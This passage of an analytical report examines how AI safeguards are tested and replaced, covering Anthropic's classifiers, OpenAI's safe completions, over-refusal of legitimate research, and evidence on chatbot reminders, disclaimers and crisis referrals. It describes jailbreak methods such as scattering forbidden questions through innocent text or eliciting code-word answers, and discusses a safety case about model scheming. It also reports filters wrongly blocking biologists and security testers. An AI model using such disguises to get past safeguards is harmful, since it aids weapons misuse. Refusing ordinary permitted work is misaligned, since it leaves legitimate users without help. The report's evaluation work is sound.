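This makes the required number of attempts manageable. Suppose experts get useful dangerous answers in 30 per cent of attempts with the old filter, and the company will accept a rate up to ten percentage points higher with the new one. The formula then requires about 440 attempts with each filter. If a filter stops all of 300 attacks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent on its failure rate against similar attacks.

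Experts may not think of the attack that a malicious user finds next month, and success in a test is only a stand-in for real harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* makes the second criticism of an argument that Google DeepMind published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it did badly on tests of stealth and awareness of its situation. The reviewers replied that ordinary software errors have caused severe harm without any stealth, so failing those tests did not establish that the model was safe.

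CAST is a reason for caution here too, but doctors could count deaths instead of relying on a stand-in measure. A company cannot ethically wait to count deaths from biological attacks, so tests by experts are the best evidence available. Because these tests are also a stand-in measure, the margin should be strict, and several teams with different methods should take part.

### Consent and harm to other people

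In Melbourne, ethics committees allowed Haines and colleagues to use patients' outcome data without asking each patient for consent. This was reasonable because the service's value was unknown, exceptions were allowed for clinical reasons, and the trial was independently monitored. Technology companies routinely compare versions of a product without asking each user, and few people would object if one tested removing a filter for mild swearing this way. The case for skipping individual consent is much weaker when the safeguard is meant to protect people in a mental health crisis.

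Where consent is necessary, it has to be informed. Willems and colleagues cite a study of leaflets for 50 non-inferiority trials of antibiotics. Participants who assessed the leaflets thought 11 explained the purpose of the trial, while experts in research methods thought only one did. A company could tell users that it is testing whether a chatbot with fewer restrictions is nearly as safe, and let them choose to keep the full protection. Announcing who has no filter would attract attackers, so the notice should go to everyone and not say who is in which group.

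Users' consent does not cover everyone at risk. A patient who stops a heart drug takes the risk and may enjoy the benefits, but a chatbot user may gain from a weaker filter while someone else receives a fraudulent email the chatbot helped write. Willems and colleagues argue that patients should judge the margin, but this doesn't apply to such harms because the people judging would not be the ones who suffer. An independent ethics committee or a regulator should set the margin instead, and no live trial should expose outsiders to severe harm.

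### Models that change before a trial ends

ABYSS followed patients for a median of three years, but Anthropic replaced its biology filter for Fable 5 about two months after launch. Large services can often finish a trial before such a change if harms become apparent quickly. They should give both arms the same model and update both at the same time. If an update is likely to change how the safeguard works, researchers should analyse the periods before and after it separately, because pooling them would be like combining heart patients from the 1970s with patients today.

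Even a good trial result can become obsolete when the model is next updated. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that every safety argument state how long it is valid and what observation would invalidate it. The reviewers worry that developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities whose absence makes the present model safe. A non-inferiority result should have an expiry condition for the same reason.

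Software engineers use regression testing to check updates, rerunning a set of old cases after every change to see whether anything has broken. For a filter, the set would include past jailbreaks and harmless requests that it once blocked by mistake. Engineers would need to add new cases regularly, because a filter can pass a familiar test and fail against new attacks. The set must also be large, because even if an updated filter blocks all 300 old jailbreaks in a test, up to 1 per cent of similar ones might still get through.

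Current guidance supports retesting but leaves the details to developers. In its guide, the AI Security Institute asks developers to plan regular retests of their safeguards, and NIST's risk framework calls for monitoring after release and a process for managing changes. Neither document sets a margin for how much worse a safeguard may become after an update. The external reviewers of DeepMind's argument add that the evidence should be more rigorous when the possible harm is more severe. By that standard, a short regression test might be enough after updating a swearing filter, while experts would need to try new attacks on an updated biology filter before its release.

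## Experiments comparing AI filters and refusals with their successors

Anthropic and OpenAI have each replaced an important safeguard after testing its successor, and both published their results. Anthropic rebuilt the filters that keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI had trained its models simply to refuse dangerous questions, and it taught them instead to give whatever part of an answer is safe. Both new safeguards did better than the old ones on most measures. But the companies ran most of the tests themselves, and no test before release can cover attacks that people invent afterwards.

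### How Anthropic's filters work

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. A language model turns the rules into many invented conversations, some harmless and some harmful, and the filters learn to tell the two kinds apart. Anthropic can therefore retrain the filters whenever it changes the rules.

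*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, a pair of filters. One checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as it is written and can stop it partway. In automated tests, the pair reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. At launch, Anthropic said the rise in refusals was not statistically significant, though the filters may still have caused one.

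The two filters were vulnerable because neither assessed the answer together with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question through a longer, innocent-looking text. Others got Claude to answer in code words, which a filter could not interpret without the request. The disguises also made Claude less capable. Its accuracy on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack and to 49 per cent under another. Some attacks that got past the filters therefore gave attackers much less than Claude's full ability, though a cleverer disguise might reduce that ability less.

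The successor works in three steps:

1. A "probe" reads the numbers that Claude computes internally while it writes. It multiplies each by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Claude has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate AI model reads the request and the answer together. About 5.5 per cent of traffic reaches this step.
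3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the separate model 0.45, and stops the answer if the total is too high.

Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it only sends an exchange on for a closer look. Training it was harder because each training example has one label for the whole conversation, but the probe has to score answers before they are finished. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless paragraph, and a naively trained probe would learn to flag such paragraphs in any conversation. The researchers therefore focused training on the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its score over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) so that a single odd word could not trigger it.

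### Misses, false alarms and cost

To find attacks that the filters missed, Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to people who could break them, with help from the bug-bounty company HackerOne. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious breach if it answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. To measure refusals, the researchers ran the final system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, without letting it affect the replies.

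The table compares it with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design and with two intermediate designs.

| Design | Serious breaches | Breaches per million attempts | Real queries refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
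| Two such filters, a cheap one screening for a better one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with the probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in cost is the clearest result. The final system adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude.

Anthropic announced that false alarms had fallen by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073 per cent of real queries, the drop is only about 32 per cent. Much of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from better training and tuning of the old design. These figures count every refusal, including justified ones, so they slightly overstate the false alarms.

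The evidence on misses is weaker than it appears from the table. At the old design's rate, the final system would have had about 3.7 serious breaches instead of one. If the two were equally strong, luck alone would produce a result this good about 15 per cent of the time. The evidence for the three newer designs taken together is stronger. They had eight breaches in 993,000 attempts, and luck alone would produce a gap that large between them and the old design less than 5 per cent of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, although attackers learn from their failures. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards partway through, and the designs protected different Claude models.

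Nobody in the reward programme found a single method for getting detailed answers to all eight questions past the two-filter design. Expert attackers outside the programme found such methods, using automated tools and much effort. Their success against the two-filter design is a good reason to expect that someone could also break the final system, although it withstood about 1,700 hours of attacks in its own programme.

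Cunningham and colleagues did not set a pass mark for the switch. This hardly matters for replacing the 2025 design, because the final system did better on all three measures. It would have mattered if Anthropic had been replacing the two-filter design. The final system uses less compute than that design and is probably harder to break, but it refuses more real queries, so someone would have had to decide how many extra refusals the other gains were worth.

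### The filters on Claude Fable 5

In 2025 Anthropic wanted its filters to target only the most dangerous misuse, as TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported. By June 2026, when it released Fable 5, it was deliberately blocking many requests that were probably harmless. With this extra blocking, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, an attacker who gets just past the filter may reach only harmless material.

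Anthropic had internal and external testers attack Fable 5's cybersecurity filters before releasing the model on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a bypass, and by 12 June the US government had learned of it and imposed export controls. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, so the bypass probably gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Still, the case shows that outsiders can quickly find a weakness that testing before release missed.

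When Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August, it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful questions and on dual-use research, which has both legitimate and dangerous applications. It published the drop in diverted questions but not how often the new version misses questions it should catch. Outsiders can therefore see the benefit to users but can't tell whether the update reduced protection.

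The next model, Fable 5.1, was better at cybersecurity tasks, so Anthropic widened the safety margin for them. Anthropic reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak in the most serious category. A filter can become more accurate while its developer applies it more broadly, so it is hard to judge progress from refusal rates alone.

### From refusals to safe completions

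OpenAI trained its older models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either answer it fully or decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this went wrong. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a request for technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

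With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began training models to judge the safety of their answers. The model first studies examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then practises on many requests, and automated graders give each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

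r = h × s

For example, a detailed set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which earns a reward of 0. A curt refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.1. An equally safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness earns 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

OpenAI also relaxed its policy on illegal activity. Models had refused anything that looked like advice on wrongdoing. Now they could give general information unless it would make the harm materially easier to carry out, but they still had to refuse anyone who stated an intention to cause harm. The change therefore partly replaced the old refusals and partly narrowed them.

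### What OpenAI's comparison found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair were meant to differ only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in many ways, so GPT-5 Thinking's better results can't be attributed to safe completions alone. An automated grader assessed four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users.

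- **Harmful requests:** The controlled models were about equally safe overall, though the new training did slightly worse on requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 gave safe answers 10 percentage points more often than o3.
- **Dual-use requests:** The new training made the controlled model safer, and GPT-5 gave safe answers 9 points more often than o3.
- **Harmless requests:** Safety was similar in the controlled pair, and the new model was slightly more helpful.

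The largest gain in helpfulness was on harmful requests, where the new controlled model scored over a point higher on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a plain refusal the lowest possible score. A model that adds safety advice when it refuses to help someone build a bomb scores higher, but society benefits little from this. The smaller gains on harmless and dual-use requests are better evidence that the change helped people with legitimate questions.

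The remaining failures also became less severe. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. The severity grader did not use OpenAI's content policy, so the relaxed rules could not have produced this result by redefining what was safe.

Human reviewers, who judged 2,000 pairs of answers without seeing the policy, broadly agreed with the automated graders. They rated 90 per cent of the new controlled model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the old model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old model's in 30 per cent.

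These results make a good case for the replacement, but leave two gaps. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures on illegal activity were probably mild, but nobody had set an acceptable increase beforehand. They also graded answers to a sample of ordinary ChatGPT requests one at a time, which would not detect a patient attacker who could ask for several safe-looking overviews and try to assemble something dangerous from them.

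### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns of a conversation. OpenAI kept these attackers out of Astra's training so that the model could not simply learn to recognise them, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. OpenAI also ran regression tests with known jailbreaks, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how Astra handled biology requests. All these tests took place before release, however, and users have much longer to experiment afterwards.

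In the card's biology results, the successor improved in one respect and got worse in another. The table converts these scores into failure rates for the models without OpenAI's separate filters.

| Failure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to severe requests | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Unnecessary refusals of harmless requests | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

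GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmless requests than its predecessor but gave more unsafe answers. Some of the increase could be noise, since the card gives no margin of error for these scores.

Astra reversed the trade-off in biology, where OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it makes twice as many unnecessary refusals as Sol, although it makes fewer overall. Suppose there is one severe request for every 1,000 harmless biology questions, and the test rates hold in real use. Astra would then refuse about 200 more harmless questions for every unsafe answer to a severe request that it avoided. Those refusals would be a small drawback if the answer would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but a large one if it was already in textbooks. The test requests included deliberately difficult ones, so the real ratio could be quite different.

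### What false alarms cost researchers

Overall refusal rates do not show how unevenly false alarms are spread among users. The final Anthropic system refuses one query in 2,000. If biologists sent 0.5 per cent of all queries and received all the refusals, the system would refuse one in ten of their queries. Cunningham and colleagues found some sign of this problem. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate filters did.

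Biologists are especially likely to be blocked by mistake because their ordinary work can resemble an attack. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic called the model's safeguards "stricter than would be ideal".

A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, describes how a researcher with a deadline left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work overnight. Codex stopped and displayed a notice about biological research that invited eligible scientists to apply for special access. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer OpenAI allowed and got the same notice. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish whether the block was a mistake. But it suggests that a filter on top of a model can cancel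 the benefit of safe completions by hiding even a partial answer.

Security researchers have similar difficulties. Anthropic deliberately blocks Fable 5 from penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, though it acknowledges that this is part of security professionals' daily work. It also blocks a large fraction of less risky tasks as a safety margin. Such false alarms can reduce safety, because attackers can exploit weaknesses that defenders fail to find.

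The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. A Fable 5 user whose question goes to the weaker model often still gets a useful answer, while the forum writer got nothing and lost a night's work. An owner who cannot yet make a filter more accurate may still be able to reduce the harm from its mistakes.

### Narrowing and verified access

Narrowing a filter by topic works well when harmless and harmful questions are about different things. This is why Anthropic's August update could let through questions about symptoms and lab results. The update did little for virologists, who may ask the same questions as someone planning an attack. Companies have therefore begun to narrow filters by user, placing fewer restrictions on people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

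In 2025 Anthropic was exempting some users from its weapons filters after checking their organisation, security practices and compliance with its policies. It has since opened a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards on several models, though not on Fable 5. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, for using its more powerful Mythos models in biology. By the time Anthropic published *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations could apply for access for both biology and cybersecurity work.

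OpenAI has similar schemes. In its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak Blue, Astra completed every task in a test of finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that verified access can remove false alarms for defenders. OpenAI also tightens its safeguards for accounts it considers risky, making Astra refuse more of their dual-use requests.

Effective vetting would strengthen the case for verified access. The filter in the earlier worked example wrongly blocked about 167 conversations for each harmful one it caught, because only one conversation in 10,000 was harmful. If vetting reduced that rate to one in a million, the same filter would wrongly block nearly 17,000 conversations for each harmful one it caught. There would then be a strong case for exempting vetted users, unless their skills and equipment made each remaining misuse far more dangerous.

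Checking someone's employer does not reveal their intentions. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and a would-be attacker could ask many of the same questions. Criminals can also steal a trusted user's account, a risk OpenAI plans for. Checking people is also slow. When the June export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

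Verified access also leaves out many legitimate users. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers, but it accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A student or an independent security researcher may have an equally good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them. These people still face the same false alarms, so the company still needs a more accurate filter.

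If vetted users agree to let reviewers read their work, the company can record which of their questions the filter would have blocked by mistake and use those cases to improve the filter for everyone else.

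## Evidence on chatbot reminders, disclaimers and crisis referrals

Reminders that a chatbot is not human, disclaimers on medical answers and referrals to crisis lines work only if people read them and then act differently, whereas a filter can stop a dangerous answer whatever the user thinks. Researchers know little about whether people do read these messages and change what they do. The evidence so far supports keeping crisis referrals while improving them, and redesigning reminders and disclaimers rather than abandoning them.

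### What the reminder laws require

Twelve American states have passed laws on "companion chatbots", which are broadly AI systems that talk like a person and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

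New York and California differ on which users companies must remind and how often. The table compares New York's rule (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025) with two California laws, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) and its successor for children, SB 1119 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

| | New York | California, SB 243 | California, SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets repeated reminders | Every user | Users the company knows are under 18 | Users under 18, or everyone if the company does not determine ages |
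| When | At the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | At least every three hours | Periodically during long conversations |
| Message | You are not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | You are dealing with an AI, in language suited to a child |

California also requires a notice for users of any age if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. New York therefore requires reminders for an adult who knowingly spends an evening talking to an AI character, but California does not.

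New York's rule is milder than some accounts suggest. The section now in force does not mention emotion, but a critic of the law interviewed in Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026) said that the reminder must also tell users that the chatbot "is unable to feel human emotion". The original bill, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), would have required a similar sentence in bold capitals.

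California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It deletes SB 243's reminder for minors, and its own notice starts on 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy, most California bills take effect on the following 1 January unless they set another date. If the deletion follows that pattern, the old reminder will end six months before the new one begins. From July 2027 the law will also limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. A three-hour reminder would then rarely appear unless a parent had raised the limits.

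### The case against reminders

In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, published an opinion paper arguing that repeatedly reminding users they are talking to a chatbot may fail and may hurt isolated users. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee summarises the argument in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Good evidence supports some steps of the argument, but others are conjecture.

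The best-supported claim, found in several studies, is that knowing a chatbot is artificial does not stop people from becoming attached to it. Interviewed for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius described the pair's research on Replika, an app that openly advertises its companions as AI. Its users formed long friendships and romances while fully aware that they were talking to AI. This is strong evidence against the idea that attached users have forgotten. But a study of people who are already attached leaves out anyone who kept their distance because an app reminded them.

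Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders might deepen attachment. There is evidence that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and decades of research link sharing intimate details with feeling close. They conjecture that reminding people they are talking to a machine would prompt them to confide more. This fits awkwardly with the first claim, because users who already know this learn nothing new from a reminder. A reminder could still affect them by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment, but then it might weaken the attachment just as easily.

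The evidence on distress is also indirect. Researchers have described a "bittersweet paradox" in which people take comfort in a chatbot but are sad that it is not human. Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users had felt suicidal after their companion behaved erratically and broke the illusion. That is a reason to take sudden changes seriously, but a short notice at a predictable time disrupts much less than an apparent change in a companion's personality.

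The most serious worry is that a reminder could lead a vulnerable person to think of dying as a way to "join" the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. Higley adds that two teenagers who died had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo accepts that it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both. Nothing in these accounts indicates that a reminder prompted the wish. They are a good reason for caution about what a chatbot tells someone in crisis, but a weak reason to drop reminders for everyone.

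Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be useful in some settings, and they want research on how to word them, when to send them and when to pause them. They do not ask legislators to repeal the laws. Laestadius would also prohibit chatbots from lying about being AI.

An expert panel of the American Psychological Association is more confident about reminders and has encouraged developers to build them in. State legislators have also continued to add rules. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a further law on chatbots and children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Its text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), leaves the reminder rule in place. From January 2027, it also forbids companies to let chatbots suggest to minors that they are human, are alive or feel human emotions.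 In California, SB 1119 will require reasonable measures against similar claims.

These newer rules may reduce attachment more than reminders do. Laestadius observes that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a little bit sentient. A notice every three hours briefly contradicts that feeling, but between notices the chatbot may keep telling users how much it missed them. Stopping such talk removes one source of the feeling, but it could also distress users who are used to an affectionate companion, so researchers need to study this change as well.

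### Testing a better reminder

The notice at the start of a conversation should stay, because it has few drawbacks and prevents deception. The repeated reminder needs redesigning, and companies could do much of this under current laws. New York sets the maximum time between reminders but not their exact wording. A company could therefore send a reminder early, while the conversation is light, so that the next one is less likely to fall due during a crisis. It could also include a suggestion to contact a friend. But New York's provision has no exception for users in distress when the three hours are up, and legislators could sensibly add one.

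A trial would settle the matter by randomly assigning adults to get no repeated reminder, the standard one or a redesigned one. California's reminder laws allow such a trial with adults who know they are talking to an AI. Researchers would follow people for several months and record how long they spend with the chatbot, how lonely they feel, how often they see other people and whether they express suicidal thoughts. Anyone in any group who expressed such thoughts would get the usual crisis help.

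Chatbot companies would have to take part. Laestadius says that they hold the relevant data and that outside researchers would struggle to get ethical approval for work with people in crisis. She wants the companies to share data and commit to publishing the results whatever they are. The companies are also needed because the study would have to be large. If one user in 1,000 expressed suicidal thoughts during the study, ruling out a 20% increase would take about 525,000 people in each group, by the formula used earlier for withdrawal trials. Studying effects on loneliness would take far fewer people, because every participant can give a loneliness score.

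Differences between state laws may also provide a natural experiment. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reports that Washington requires hourly reminders for minors, while neighbouring Oregon requires them every three hours. Researchers could compare teenagers in the two states after the laws take effect in 2027. The comparison would be rough, since each law also introduces other protections, and useless if companies applied the strictest rule everywhere.

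### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

While reminders have spread, disclaimers on medical answers have almost vanished. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to language models from successive years, and gave 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions to models that can interpret images. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to 0.97 per cent in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025 for the images.

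An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it acknowledged that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor was not enough, so the figures do not show that chatbots have stopped referring people to doctors. Such referrals may matter more than a statement about the chatbot's qualifications. The strict definition may also help explain why the figures conflict with other research. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) cites publications that found disclaimers in about 70 to 100 per cent of chatbots' health answers, though those publications may also have used different models and questions.

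The decline in disclaimers amounts to a withdrawal, whether or not the companies intended it. Training a model to be more helpful could have removed them as a side effect. Better medical answers might have made them less necessary, but a model that is right more often may also persuade more people when it is wrong. Denecke and Gabarron note that companies removed disclaimers despite little evidence on whether they protected anyone. That lack of evidence also makes it hard to say how much users have lost.

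### Whether disclaimers change what people do

Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 adults, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges between a user and a medical chatbot. The exchanges covered chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Ten of the chatbot's answers were accurate and five were not. Seven of the 15 carried a disclaimer. After each exchange, participants rated whether the advice was accurate, whether they would follow it and whether they would seek a second opinion.

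People were fairly good at spotting bad advice, but they still needed protection. Depending on the exchange, between 11 and 36 per cent thought an inaccurate answer was accurate. The most convincing inaccurate answer told a user with a headache and disturbed vision that the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration.

Disclaimers had no consistent relationship with seeking a second opinion. The share who said they would seek one ranged from 50 to 89 per cent in exchanges with a disclaimer and from 41 to about 88 per cent in those without. The 41 per cent is doubtful, since the paper's other percentages leave more than a fifth of the responses to that exchange unaccounted for. Even without that figure, the two ranges overlap heavily.

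The advice seems to have mattered more than the disclaimer. In the exchange with a disclaimer that led most people to seek a second opinion, the chatbot had told the user that heartburn is "never dangerous", and 77 per cent of participants judged that advice inaccurate. Bad advice about chest pain had almost the same effect without a disclaimer.

This is weak evidence that disclaimers fail. Denecke and Gabarron did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. The wording of the disclaimers also differed between exchanges. No clinician checked which answers were accurate, and participants reported only what they thought they would do. A disclaimer matters most as a safeguard when the answer is wrong, and only the heartburn exchange included a disclaimer on a wrong answer. Denecke and Gabarron call the study exploratory.

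They recommend warnings that fit the symptom and include instructions, such as calling an ambulance for chest pain. Their study did not compare such warnings with general ones, but a specific warning could do more good even if it misses some urgent cases, provided people take it seriously. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about symptoms need urgent care. A general disclaimer that persuades an extra 4 per cent of everyone to see a doctor would help two of the 50 and send 38 others unnecessarily. If a specific warning appears in only 100 conversations, including 40 of the urgent ones, and persuades an extra 20 per cent, it would help eight people who need care and send 12 who don't.

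The evidence does not support restoring the old disclaimer to every answer, but it also doesn't show that removing it was safe. It would be reasonable to put specific warnings on answers about dangerous symptoms now, since they have little downside, and to test whether a general disclaimer provides any further benefit.

The missing study would have two parts. In the first, researchers would give volunteers invented cases and randomly vary whether the chatbot's answer was right and whether it came with no disclaimer, a general one or a specific warning. The cases would have to be invented because it is unethical to deliberately give sick people wrong advice. In the second, a chatbot company would randomly assign real users with health questions to the same three disclaimer conditions and ask them a week later whether they had seen a doctor. Clinicians could then review a sample of the conversations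 to check whether the users who needed care had sought it, since a rise in visits would not be a success if most of the extra visits were unnecessary.

### How chatbots respond to people in crisis

All twelve state laws also require companies to detect users' suicidal thoughts and refer those users to help. New York's version, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires "reasonable efforts" to detect such thoughts and a notice that points the user to a service such as 988, the American suicide and crisis line. A referral works only if the chatbot recognises the crisis, the person contacts the service, and the service helps them.

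In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues audited chatbot answers to 2,046 messages selected from public collections of conversations about mental health. The messages covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, drug problems and dangerous risk-taking. Five language models answered each message three times, and another model graded the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following rules that psychologists had designed. Human experts rated some of the answers to check the grader.

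Several models responded reliably when people said plainly that they were in crisis. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and DeepSeek's v3.2-exp rarely gave harmful answers, but OpenAI's older gpt-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and xAI's Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk badly, relied on stock phrases and often misjudged the user's situation. Earlier work that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues cite also found that commercial chatbots sometimes fail to recommend urgent help when the risk is high.

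The audit probably overstates the problem in some ways, because the models it tested were no longer among the best by late 2026 and a finished app may have separate software that adds a referral when the model does not. It probably also understates the problem, because each test was a single message. Someone who reveals despair gradually over weeks gives only indirect signs, which the models handled worst. The grades measured whether the whole answer was appropriate, so they are not a direct count of missed referrals.

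### Whether people act on a referral

In *Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform for increasing the use of crisis services*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) worked with Koko, an online peer-support service, to test whether a short automated exchange would lead more people to use crisis services. Software identified users whose posts suggested a crisis, and all of them received referrals. A randomly chosen group also went through the exchange, which asked what might stop them from using a crisis service and responded to the reason they gave.

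Only about 22 per cent of people in crisis said they were very likely to use the referrals. One of the most common reasons for reluctance was that they just wanted someone to talk to. Several hours later, those who had received the extra exchange were 23 per cent more likely to report having used crisis services.

This trial is the best evidence that a prompt can lead more people to seek help. However, only 41 per cent of participants answered the follow-up, and those who did may have differed from the rest. More importantly, both groups got the referral, so the trial supports adding something to a referral but doesn't show how much a phone number alone helps.

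One case suggests that repeating a referral may not be enough. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Raine's parents are suing OpenAI over matters that include its changed instructions on self-harm. OpenAI has said in court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That is the company's account, and a single case cannot establish how often referrals fail, but it illustrates why the number of referrals is a poor measure of protection.

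From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. An increase in referrals could mean that more users were in crisis, that detection had improved or that the software was mistaking figures of speech for suicidal thoughts. The count would be far more informative if companies also reported how many people followed the referral, and if independent reviewers checked a sample of conversations for crises the chatbot had missed.

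### Keeping the conversation going

Critics say automatic referrals can end a conversation that was helping. The evidence for this is limited, and the users and professionals who rated refusals in the study described earlier were divided. The stock phrases that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found make the complaint more plausible. So do the findings from Koko, since a person who wants someone to talk to may take being given a phone number as the end of the conversation.

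The complaint is about stopping the conversation, which neither New York's section nor SB 243 requires. Both require a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, and the chatbot can continue after showing it. A company that ends the chat is going beyond these rules, perhaps because it fears being blamed for what the chatbot might write next.

Some newer laws cover conversations that continue after a crisis referral. Tobey and colleagues report that Oregon requires "additional intervention", based on clinical best practice, for a user who still expresses suicidal thoughts after getting the referral. Colorado and Georgia also require a plan for repeated or severe signs of crisis. Under SB 1119, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat to a child must notify a linked parent, offer a direct connection to 988 or a similar line, or both. It must not notify the parent if that could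 put the child in serious danger.

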